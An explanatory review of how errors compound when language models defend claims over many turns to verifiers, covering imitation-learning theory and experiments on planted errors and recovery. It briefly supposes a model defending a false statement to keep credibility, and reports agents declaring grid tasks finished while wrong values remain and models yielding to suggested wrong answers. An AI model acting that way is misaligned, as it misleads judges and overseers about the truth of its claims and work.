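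Retracting a statement probably makes a model somewhat less credible, because a judge who has seen one false statement has reason to doubt the others. But some judges may trust the model more for admitting a mistake. If a judge trusts it much less after a retraction, the model may do better by defending the statement than by withdrawing it.

| Exchange | What a slip costs | What the learner needs |
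|---|---|---|
| Sum-check | Almost always the whole exchange | Correct messages throughout, checked before sending |
| Separate challenges, all must pass | Usually the whole exchange, though later challenges get no harder | Very high accuracy on each challenge |
| Separate challenges with a pass mark | One challenge | Accuracy comfortably above the pass mark |
| Proof assistant with retries | Time and one attempt | Reading errors, finding the faulty step and abandoning dead ends |
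| Free argument | Time and perhaps credibility | Noticing a false statement, withdrawing it and revising what depended on it |

### Checking before sending

Training a model to recover from errors can raise its success rate only where the rules allow it to retract or try again. If a strict verifier allows neither, the model has to make fewer first errors or catch them before it sends the message.

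Shu and colleagues' general advice for sum-check is to test the first message against the claimed total before the live exchange starts. The mistaken 6t + 5 would pass this test, as it passed the verifier's. Comparing the message with a direct calculation at a third point works better. At t = 2, the direct calculation gives g(2, 0) + g(2, 1) = 5 + 9 = 14. The honest message also gives 14, but the mistaken one gives 17. At a random point, this test would miss the error one time in 101, the same as the verifier's challenge, but here the model could still change its message.

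A model can go further and rehearse the whole exchange. Sum-check is a public-coin protocol, so the verifier's messages are just random choices, and the model can play both parties by generating those choices itself. If its program contains an error, the rehearsal will probably end in rejection and the model can fix the program. A rehearsal won't catch a number that the model miscopies later, in the live exchange. It also uses part of the ten minutes that the benchmark allows for everything.

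Some evidence suggests that such checks help. When Shu and colleagues gave one model practical instructions that included validating messages before sending them, it passed 14 of 40 interactive tasks instead of 9. But the validation mostly checked message format, and the instructions also covered time limits and saving the verifier's replies, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from checking.

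The rules also allow a model to retract what it writes in its private working. If it writes 6t + 5 in its notes, tests it at t = 2 and replaces it with 4t + 6, the verifier receives only the corrected message. Learning to repair mistakes can therefore help even with sum-check, provided that the model makes the repair before it sends the message.

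## How does error grow with the number of turns?

In sum-check, a prover can't recover from a mistake, and the earliest bounds on behaviour cloning assume the same of every task. In that worst case, a learner that departs from the demonstrator's behaviour never returns to it, and the total error can grow with the square of the number of turns. Later bounds depend on how hard it is to learn whole transcripts, and some of them don't contain the number of turns. The theory covers sequential decisions in general, so it applies to a prover answering a verifier whenever its assumptions hold. The experiments are less direct evidence about this setting because they use simulated robots and long single outputs.

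### From a first slip to a quadratic loss

The quadratic growth goes back to Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. A short derivation appears in Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. Suppose that a model with no mistakes so far makes one at its next turn with probability e, and that it then loses that turn and every later one. For the first mistake to come at turn t, the model needs t − 1 good turns and then a bad one, which has probability e(1 − e)<sup>t−1</sup>. It then loses H − t + 1 turns. On average it loses

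H · e + (H − 1) · e(1 − e) + (H − 2) · e(1 − e)<sup>2</sup> + … + 1 · e(1 − e)<sup>H−1</sup>

turns. When e·H is small, this is close to e·H(H + 1)/2, which grows with the square of H. With a 1% error rate and 20 turns, the sum is 1.97 turns. With 40 turns it is 7.2, so an exchange twice as long costs almost four times as much. More turns bring more chances to slip, and each early slip also ruins more turns.

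An interactive proof usually has one verdict at the end. Under the same assumptions, the model fails if it makes a mistake on any turn. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 18.2%, over 20 turns and 33.1% over 40, which is less than double. Verifiability is measured by accepted exchanges, so this slower growth is the relevant one for a prover. The quadratic law matters when a judge scores each reply separately.

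A real model's error rate varies from turn to turn. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates a general theorem that uses the average rate, e, at which the model's action differs from the demonstrator's in contexts from the demonstrator's own exchanges. If each turn carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the model's expected total penalty over H turns exceeds the demonstrator's by at most H²e.

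The proof is short if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same context. Until the model first disagrees with the demonstrator, its contexts are exactly those the demonstrator would have produced. The chance that they ever disagree is at most the sum of the error rates over all turns, which is H·e for H turns with error rate e. A disagreement adds at most H to the loss, so the expected extra loss is at most H · H·e. If there is only one verdict, a disagreement adds at most 1 and the bound is H·e. With a 1% error rate and 20 turns, these bounds are 4 turns and 20%.

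Quadratic growth can occur even when a second mistake cancels the first. For example, a model might have to say at every turn whether the number of queries so far is odd or even, working this out from its own last reply. After one slip, every reply is wrong until another slip corrects the error. At a 1% slip rate, an average of 1.86 of the first 20 replies are wrong. This average follows the same formula as Kääriäinen's 2006 sequence-prediction example, which Ross and colleagues cite to show that the H²e bound has the right order of growth.

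### How many transcripts does it take?

These bounds take the error rate as given, but a developer chooses the number of transcripts and has to find out the error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues instead bound the loss after N transcripts, for tasks with a finite set S of states (here, the contexts in which the model has to act). If the demonstrator is deterministic, cloning loses at most about |S|H²/N in total reward, ignoring constant factors. They also prove that no learner can do better on every such task, even if it can question the demonstrator during training.

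The tasks that force this loss contain rare contexts, and learning the right reply in one doesn't help the model in another. For example, a verifier might have a long list of unusual queries, and the model must memorise an unrelated reply for each query at each turn. A model that has never seen a particular query at turn 7 can only guess, even if it saw the same query at turn 3. It therefore errs at a rate of roughly |S|/N, and if a wrong guess also makes it fail every later turn, its total error grows quadratically with the number of turns.

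Few provers face anything this arbitrary. In the counting procedure, splitting a count takes the same skill at every level, so practice at one level helps at the others. Rajaraman and colleagues also note that after a single demonstration, cloning has no loss on Ross and Bagnell's own example. That example shows how much loss a given error rate can cause, but not that cloning would produce the errors.

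The lower bound also assumes that the learner doesn't know how its actions change the state. If it does, and the demonstrator is deterministic, Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm with a loss of at most about |S|H<sup>3/2</sup>/N. The algorithm copies the demonstrator in familiar states and uses its knowledge of the task to choose sensible behaviour in the others. A developer with the verifier's code has this knowledge, since the code determines which queries can follow each reply, but nobody has such code for a human judge. The number of possible conversations is too large for any of these bounds to give a useful figure for a language model, so the only practical lesson is that access to the verifier can help.

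### Bounding whole transcripts at once

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), Foster, Block and Misra considered the probability of entire exchanges instead of summing over turns. The log loss suits this approach because its total over a transcript is −log of the transcript's probability. Minimising the total therefore selects the model under which the demonstrator's transcripts are most likely.

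To compare the exchanges that two provers produce with the same verifier, they used the Hellinger distance. If P(o) is the probability of exchange o when the demonstrator is the prover, and Q(o) is its probability when the model is, then

D² = the sum over all exchanges o of (√P(o) − √Q(o))².

D² is 0 if the two provers produce every exchange equally often, and 2 if they never produce the same exchange.

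*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, by Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, restates the main guarantee with its constants. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class Π of |Π| models, one of which behaves exactly like the demonstrator, and that it receives n independent transcripts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model that makes the transcripts most likely satisfies

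D² ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The horizon H doesn't appear in this bound. The guarantee holds for any rule for generating the next context from the previous one, and therefore for any verifier.

A bound on D² becomes a bound on verifiability in two steps. Let f be the probability that the verifier rejects the model, and suppose that it always accepts the demonstrator, as it does an honest transcript generator. Grouping all exchanges into accepted and rejected ones can't increase the Hellinger distance, so

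D² ≥ (√0 − √f)² + (√1 − √(1 − f))² = 2 − 2√(1 − f) ≥ f.

The rejection probability is therefore at most D², and verifiability is at least 1 − 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n. Unlike the bound based on agreement, this one also covers a demonstrator who chooses at random between two valid proofs, because a model that chooses between them with the same probabilities has a Hellinger distance of zero from the demonstrator.

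If the demonstrator sometimes fails, the guarantee is weaker, because the model's acceptance rate can fall below the demonstrator's by as much as D, rather than D². If D² is 0.01, a model that imitates an infallible demonstrator fails at most 1% of the time, while one that imitates a fallible demonstrator could have an acceptance rate up to 10 percentage points below the demonstrator's. If every turn is scored, so that the total can reach H, both bounds must be multiplied by H. They are independent of the number of turns only when the total reward for an exchange has a fixed limit, as it does with a single verdict.

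More turns don't necessarily mean more failures, even though each turn is another chance to slip, because longer transcripts also contain more training examples. If the model needs the same skill at every turn, n transcripts of 40 turns give it twice as much practice as n transcripts of 20 turns. Suppose this halves the error rate from 1% to 0.5%. Then the chance of a slip somewhere in 40 turns is 1 − 0.995<sup>40</sup>, or 18.2%, the same as for 20 turns at a 1% error rate. The 33.1% calculated earlier came from keeping the error rate at 1% as the exchange grew.

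### Where the horizon can hide

The guarantee weakens as log|Π| grows, where log|Π| measures how much information the learner needs to single out one model. If the model uses the same parameters at every turn, |Π| need not depend on the horizon H. But if it has to learn a separate rule for each turn, with |Π<sub>1</sub>| possibilities per rule, then |Π| = |Π<sub>1</sub>|<sup>H</sup> and log|Π| = H · log|Π<sub>1</sub>|. The number of transcripts needed then grows in proportion to H, even with one verdict.

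The same calculation reconciles the two theories. In Rajaraman and colleagues' setting, the learner chooses one of |A| actions in each of |S| states at each of H turns, so log|Π| = |S| · H · log|A|. Multiplying by H, because there is a reward at every turn, gives a loss of at most about 2|S|H² · log|A| / n, which is their rate apart from the factor log|A|. One factor of H comes from the reward at every turn, and the other from having to learn a separate policy for each turn.

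Whether a longer exchange requires more learning depends on its subject. Splitting a count for the tenth time requires nothing new, but a defence of a medical recommendation may move from dosage to trial design to the patient's other drugs, and each extra turn may require knowledge that the earlier ones didn't. A language model has the same number of parameters in both cases, so log|Π| is formally the same. But a small model might be able to represent the expert's first three replies and not the next three. The guarantee would then fail, because no model in the class would match the demonstrator.

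The bound does not give a realistic estimate of how much data a neural network needs. Amit and colleagues' greatest-common-divisor model had 6.3 million parameters. If each takes 16 bits, log|Π| is about 70 million, and the bound requires 1.4 billion transcripts to guarantee 90% verifiability. The model reached 96.0% with about ten million annotated examples. The bound also assumes that training finds the most likely model in the class, which nobody can guarantee for a real network.

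### When the model can't match the demonstrator

All of this assumes realizability. Without it, the log loss can choose a poor model over an excellent one. For example, suppose the demonstrator writes 300-token defences and training has to choose between two models:

- Model A predicts 999 out of 1,000 transcripts perfectly. The other transcript is of an unusual kind, and A gives each of its tokens a probability of only 1/1,000.
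- Model B gives every token of every transcript a probability of 0.9933.

A's loss on the unusual transcript is 300 · log 1,000, or about 2,072, which adds 2.07 to its average loss over all transcripts. B has a loss of 2.02 on every transcript. Training therefore selects B, which reproduces 13% of transcripts, over A, which reproduces 99.9%. In squared Hellinger distance, B is more than 600 times as far from the demonstrator as A. With 30-token defences and the same token probabilities, training still selects B, but B is only about 96 times as far away as A. If A gave any demonstrated token a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite, and training would select almost any other model instead.

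Rohatgi and colleagues study this ratio in general and call it the approximation factor, C. The learned model's D² is at most C times that of the best model in the class, plus a sampling error that shrinks with more data. For ordinary next-token prediction, C can be infinite. But if no model gives a token less than 1/W of the demonstrator's probability, C is at most on the order of H · log W, for a fixed chance of failure. In some cases C is that large even with unlimited data.

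Changing the loss, for instance by mixing a little of the demonstrator's own probabilities into the model's during training, can remove the dependence on W but not the dependence on H. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method that adds up separate losses for each step has an approximation factor that grows at least linearly with H in the worst case. A loss for one step doesn't measure whether the model can carry out the steps that follow.

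A simpler example shows the same problem. Suppose the demonstrator opens half its defences with a direct calculation and half with a proof by contradiction, and the model can carry out the calculation but not the proof. If the model always opened with the calculation, the verifier would accept every exchange. Next-token prediction instead teaches it to choose each opening half the time, like the demonstrator, so it fails in half of its exchanges.

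The linear lower bound rules out a better general guarantee, but it doesn't show that a deployed language model will lose much. Its proof uses separate parameters for each step, while a language model uses the same parameters at every step. The best model in the proof's construction is also only 2<sup>−H</sup> away from the demonstrator in D². At 20 steps, even 20 times that distance is about 0.00002, which would cause no noticeable failures.

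In principle, a learner can avoid this growth by using the ρ-estimator, a statistical method that compares pairs of models on whole transcripts and limits how much any one transcript can count for or against a model. In the example with 300 tokens, the unusual transcript would count against A only about twice as much as each ordinary one counts for A, so the estimator would choose A by a wide margin. The estimator's approximation factor is a constant that doesn't depend on H. But the learner has to search for a model that does well against every other model in the class, which is impractical for large networks.

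Rohatgi and colleagues also give reason to think this difficulty is hard to avoid. They study a simplified language model in which the features are fixed and training only adjusts their weights. If an unproved assumption from cryptography holds, no efficient algorithm can make the approximation factor grow much more slowly than a power of H. When there are only two tokens, learning the sequence in blocks of K steps reduces the factor to about H/K, but the computation required rises steeply with K.

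The best evidence on how much this matters in practice comes from simulated robots. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) trained learners with only partial observations to imitate a demonstrator that had access to the simulator's true state. The learners could not match the demonstrator exactly, so the setting was misspecified. The loss from behaviour cloning rose strongly as the horizon increased from 50 to 450 steps, even after adjusting for total reward and per-step prediction error. Foster and colleagues had found little such growth in similar tasks where the learner could represent the demonstrator. The comparison suggests that misspecification is a more basic cause of compounding than a shortage of demonstrations.

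Error growth also depends on how predictably the hidden information changes. Suppose the learner misreads the true state with a small probability δ at each step. If the state changes predictably, the learner can combine its observations, and *To Distill or Decide?* shows that an ideal imitator's total loss stays on the order of δ for any horizon H. If the state is redrawn at random at every step, earlier observations are useless, and the imitator's behaviour can differ from the demonstrator's by an amount on the order of δ·H. A prover that copies a demonstrator who has private notes could face either situation. It can gradually infer a fact that stays fixed throughout the exchange, but it can't infer the result of a new private lookup at each turn.

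Nobody has run the corresponding experiment with an interactive proof, but the greatest-common-divisor results fit the same explanation, since a small network may be able to represent each annotated step but not the whole calculation at once. If so, showing more of the demonstrator's working reduces misspecification, and may reduce error in a long exchange more than collecting more transcripts of the same kind would.

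### Must accuracy decay exponentially?

According to a popular argument, no amount of training can make long outputs reliable. Yann LeCun presented it on a slide that PPC Land quotes in *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. If each token has a probability e of leading outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>, which falls exponentially towards zero as n grows. This probability halves about every 70 tokens when e is 1%, and about every 700 when e is 0.1%.

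Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. LeCun mentions independence on his slide. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

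Independence is actually more than the argument needs. The probability of a flawless output is always

(1 − e<sub>1</sub>) · (1 − e<sub>2</sub>) · … · (1 − e<sub>H</sub>),

where e<sub>t</sub> is the chance of a mistake at step t if every earlier step was right. This holds however strongly the errors depend on one another. The decay is exponential if these rates stay above some fixed level, and it can stop altogether if they fall quickly enough. The formula also has nothing to do with compounding error. It gives the chance that no first mistake occurs, and what happens after a mistake doesn't affect it.

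The argument depends on two empirical claims, that the rate of first mistakes doesn't fall as exchanges get longer and that the model can't recover from a mistake. Foster and colleagues' theorem gives a case where the rate does fall. With a fixed number of transcripts, a realizable demonstrator and the same skill used at every turn, the bound on failure stays the same as exchanges get longer, so the average error per turn has to shrink roughly in proportion to 1/H, where H is the number of turns.

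*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proposes another reason why the rate might fall. It divides tokens into a few key ones, such as factual claims and logical operators, and a majority that are easy to predict from the surrounding text. If an output of n tokens has k key tokens, its chance of being correct is roughly (1 − e<sub>key</sub>)<sup>k</sup> · (1 − e<sub>non</sub>)<sup>n−k</sup>, where e<sub>key</sub> and e<sub>non</sub> are the error rates for key and other tokens. The paper cites a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend strongly on distant context. If only those tokens could be wrong, each with a 1% chance of error, an output of 1,000 tokens would be correct about 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had that chance of error.

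That is a large difference, but the decay is still exponential if 9% of tokens are key at every length, because k then grows in proportion to n. The decay changes form only if k grows more slowly than n. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, but acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on a single benchmark. The hypothesis is plausible for a long essay built on a few central claims, but much less plausible for a strict protocol such as sum-check, where every round adds new numbers that all have to be right.

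Other measurements show accuracy falling faster than exponentially. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models repetitive tasks with a single correct output. The share of flawless outputs stayed close to 100% for short sequences, then dropped towards zero around a characteristic length. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long procedures, extrapolated from accuracy at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, assuming a constant error rate per entry. At greater lengths, most models did worse than this predicted, although Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) followed the prediction on two tasks.

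The sustained-focus study attributes the drop in the share of flawless outputs to the effect of earlier steps on later ones, and describes this as errors compounding. But that share depends on the rate of first mistakes, and every step before a first mistake is correct. The model's own earlier mistakes therefore can't explain why the rate rises. Length itself probably does, because a longer context may make it harder for the model to keep track of where it is. For a prover, this is a separate problem from covariate shift, and examples of repair wouldn't solve it.

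### What recovery changes

Some people have also questioned the assumption that mistakes are final. In a forum discussion, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant points out that a model can write down a wrong intermediate answer, notice the problem and correct it. The chance that the answer is wrong then rises and falls again, which is impossible if errors can only accumulate. Fridman similarly suggested to LeCun that training might pull a model back towards the truth.

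Some formal work still assumes that a model can't recover from an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses long outputs with a measure of distance that can't shrink as the sequences get longer, so no later token can undo an earlier error. That assumption fits sum-check, but not a model's private working or a proof assistant that allows retries.

Miranda suggests a simple alternative with two states, on track and off track. At each turn, a model that is on track slips with probability e, and a model that is off track recovers with probability r. In the long run, the model must leave the track as often as it returns. If p is the share of time it spends off track, then

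(1 − p) · e = p · r, and so p = e / (e + r).

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, p is 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%. This share doesn't grow with the length of the exchange. The next table compares the model with one that has the same slip rate but never recovers.

| Turns | Average turns off track, no recovery | Average turns off track, r = 0.2 | Off track at the end, no recovery | Off track at the end, r = 0.2 |
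|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 1.97 | 0.77 | 18.2% | 4.7% |
| 40 | 7.23 | 1.73 | 33.1% | 4.8% |
| 80 | 25.3 | 3.63 | 55.2% | 4.8% |

When errors on every turn count, recovery turns quadratic growth into roughly linear growth. When only the final state counts, the failure rate levels off. A recovery rate of 20% per turn is enough for this, although the model still stays off track for an average of five turns after each slip. If the model slips and recovers at the same rate of 1% per turn, it eventually spends half its time off track. This happens in the example of the odd and even replies, where the model can recover only by slipping again.

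Which column applies depends on the rules of the exchange. Under a strict verifier, r is close to zero for messages already sent. Where retraction is possible, r also depends on the model's ability to recover, and it may be well below 0.2 or may fall as more of the conversation builds on the mistake. The two-state model assumes that both rates stay constant over time, which is as much a simplification as the constant error rate in LeCun's formula.

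To measure r, researchers have to put a mistake into the model's context and record what the model writes next. They can't measure it by counting flawless outputs, because an output with a mistake counts as a failure whether or not the model repaired the mistake.

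## What do models do after their own mistakes?

Experiments suggest that neither the slip rate nor the recovery rate in Miranda's two-state model stays constant. After a mistake, many language models slip more often, and some don't recover until someone else supplies the right value. Most of this evidence comes from sums, puzzles and coding tasks, where no verifier questions the model. One benchmark does use formal verifiers, but it counts failures without tracing how one mistake leads to the next.

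### Planted errors in a running sum

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which every step is easy. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and states the result, without writing out any working. If the user names "alarm" (25) and then "coach" (32), the correct replies are 25 and then 57.

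The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All but the smallest model in each family got the first turn right almost every time. But within 15 turns, fewer than half of the runs were still free of errors, even for the best model, Qwen3-32B. A model that was right 99% of the time at every turn would complete 15 turns without an error 86% of the time.

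Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the exchange went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so errors carried over from earlier totals can't explain the fall. Either a longer context is harder to use whatever it contains, or earlier mistakes make new ones more likely.

To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was still lower than at turn 1, which suggests that a longer context reduces accuracy. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose, even though the context length stayed the same. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from next-token prediction, because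 after many wrong totals, another wrong total is a likely continuation.

Larger models handled length better, but not past errors. Three models of more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but all three got worse as the share of errors in the history rose.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram et al., 2026) found a similar weakness in commercial models on harder problems. The researchers placed a wrong answer in the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply, then asked for a solution without hinting that anything was wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed up to 38% worse in mathematics and 40% worse in coding. When the same mistake appeared five times instead of once, performance fell by at least another 14%. On multiple-choice questions,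 wrong options chosen at random also lowered performance, so a mistake can do harm even if the model would not have made it itself.

Self-conditioning makes the two-state model's predictions too optimistic. After a language model recovers from its mistakes, they remain in the context and can make another mistake more likely.

### When thinking helps

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on, which write private reasoning before each reply, showed no self-conditioning in the running-sum task. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for correct answers rather than likely continuations. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may reduce those turns' influence. The models' new reasoning didn't refer back to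 their earlier answers.

Other ways of adding reasoning worked less well. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step still got worse as the researchers put more errors into the history. Instructions to recheck the old total at every turn helped Gemma3 at first, but the checks filled the context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from the same instructions, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

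On harder problems, thinking doesn't always protect a model. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The next table gives the share of correct answers on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
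|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% |

The strongest models lost only a few points, while GPT-OSS-20B lost almost two thirds of its accuracy. Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the loss on most tasks. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, the models' new attempts were closer in structure to the failed draft than attempts made without it.

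A few strong open models wrote the drafts, so most of the models in the table were reading other models' mistakes. But Cheng and colleagues also ran GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly on its own previous attempt, and its accuracy gradually declined. When they instead took a majority vote over independent attempts, accuracy rose.

The two studies' results on thinking may differ because the running-sum history held only totals, while a failed solution also contains reasoning that the model can follow again. If so, a thinking prover should be safer in sum-check, where its messages are lists of numbers, than in an argument before a judge, where its earlier reasoning stays in view.

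### Wrong values that stay

A model may avoid new mistakes but never correct an earlier one. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested this by planting a single error. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed 400 records, one per message. For each record, it wrote a running count of the records, copied a code and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead.

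The count only goes up by one, and the model never got it wrong in 20 runs, or 8,000 steps. Recognising duplicates became harder. The risk of a first error in recognising them rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards, partly because the model sometimes had to match a code with one it had seen hundreds of steps earlier.

Serval then repeated the runs and, at around step 100, raised the count in one of the model's own replies by ten. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number and was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later, so the recovery rate in this test was close to zero. At the earlier table's rate of 20% per turn, nearly every run would have recovered in that time.

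As with the false split into five and four, the model is probably applying its usual rule to a false number. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every later message, all 20 runs returned to that count within two steps. The model could use the true count when given it, but didn't work it out without the reminder.

The count also went wrong easily without a planted error. Putting a block of irrelevant text before each message disrupted it in all 20 runs, and a repetition on a second machine gave the same result. The sums of two numbers were affected far less, if at all. Even a useful block, listing the codes seen so far, disrupted the count in every run. In a later test of 200 steps with the irrelevant text, the count failed in 15 of 20 runs. It failed in none when an exact reminder came before every message, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder.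 A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, only four returned to the true count and kept it to the end.

These results come from one small model on an artificial task, but they matter for a prover because a verifier's queries also put new text between the prover's replies. A verifier can restate the current claim in every query without weakening soundness, since this gives the prover no new information. Restating the claim might keep the model from losing track of a number. It wouldn't repair a false split, because the verifier would then be restating the false claim.

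One wrong value can block a task that the model could otherwise finish. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) examined 767 failed searches by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, where the first error was always to confuse a new item with a duplicate. When the researchers corrected that step, the same models completed many of the searches, and more often than when they retried from the same point without the correction. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback but can often fix an error when given its location.

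### When someone doubts the answer

A verifier or judge may prompt the model to recheck its answer. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested how five models react to doubt in four-turn dialogues. The user poses a math word problem, the model answers, the user questions the answer, and the model replies. The user's challenge was "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer quoted, or "Shouldn't it be 36?", where 36 was never the right answer. The ranges below cover all three challenges, for problems that have an answer.

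| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | at most 62.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly kept their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek corrected most of its wrong answers but also abandoned many right ones. Because 95% of its original answers were right, these changes did more harm than good. Out of 1,000 questions, it would abandon about 410 right answers and correct at most 35 wrong ones.

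The correction rates are rough because the better models made few mistakes on these problems. Claude made only about 50, so the gap between 11.8% and 23.5% is about six answers. Claude kept nearly all its right answers here, although Lachenmaier and colleagues describe it as over-correcting. That description fits better on the 2,600 problems with no answer, where Claude answered 36 in 1,127 cases after the user suggested that number.

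A strict verifier asks its questions whether the prover's answer is right or wrong, so a question alone isn't evidence of a mistake. A prover that becomes more willing to change its answers may just move from GPT-4o's behaviour to DeepSeek's. The prover has to get better at identifying which of its statements are false.

### Wrong turns in longer conversations

Conversations are less controlled than these tests, and a model can go wrong for several reasons at once. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through 542 programming tasks, each with eight turns of changing requests. Depending on the model, some behaviour that had been correct earlier broke in 40–73% of tasks, and later turns rarely restored it. But every turn also brought a new request, and the model could have broken working code while handling it, even without an earlier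 mistake.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of AI agents, which are models that act through tools. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% in simulated online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. These figures depend on subjective judgments about what went wrong.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested more directly how a model's own replies influence its later answers. They built on a finding by Laban and colleagues that models often do worse when a user reveals a task bit by bit than when the full instruction comes at once. One reason is that models commit to an answer before they have all the information. Li and colleagues took finished conversations of this kind, replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages,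 and had the model write its final answer again. The five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

Replacing the model's earlier replies with a placeholder word raised the average score by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, over 2,973 conversations. In a smaller sample, the gain was 0.069, and it was 0.068 when the researchers repeated the word to match the length of each original reply. The benefit therefore came from removing what the model had written, not from shortening the context.

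Individual turns differ greatly from the average. Li and colleagues chose 237 conversations in which the model did worse than when it was given the full instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. This share probably overstates the harm done by single replies, since the researchers picked conversations that had gone badly and tried about six replacements in each. Still, most replacements did not change the result, which suggests the damage comes from a few turns.

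Training can apparently close much of the gap between the two ways of giving instructions. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer in a long conversation as they would after a single full instruction. The models reached 92–100% of their single-turn performance.

### Hiding a mistake that still counts

These results suggest that deleting a model's mistakes from its context might help. Sinha and colleagues did a version of this by keeping only the most recent turns, and Gemma3 12B then sustained the running sum for longer. Dropping older turns works in this task because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word.

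Deleting a mistake from the history is riskier when the mistake has effects outside the conversation. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up values and entering them. The researchers stopped 319 runs after an agent entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there. They then measured how many of the next few entries, usually including the wrong one, were right at the end.

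A truthful note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of equal length. In another version, the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. This lowered the share from 50% to 44%.

In an interactive proof, the verifier's record corresponds to the grid. If the model has sent 6t + 5 in the sum-check example, deleting that message from its context doesn't change the claim of 47 that it must defend to the verifier. If the rules allow withdrawals, deleting the false message makes matters worse, because the model can't withdraw a statement that is missing from its context.

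Agents don't reliably notice such errors themselves. Pakhomov and colleagues drew their cases from 1,350 runs, of which the agents declared 1,074 finished. In 393 of those, a wrong value that the agent had entered was still in place.

### Agents before formal verifiers

Shu and colleagues' benchmark, MERLIN-BENCH, is the closest of these tests to interactive proof, because its agents defend claims to verifiers that have been proved sound. Of its 100 cases, 36 require the agent to send a single certificate, 24 use existing tools such as Lean, and 40 are exchanges of several rounds, including sum-check and graph non-isomorphism. Over three evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 21.0 of the 40 multi-round cases and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 9.3. In single evaluations, Claude 5 Opus passed 18 and Kimi K3 passed 3.

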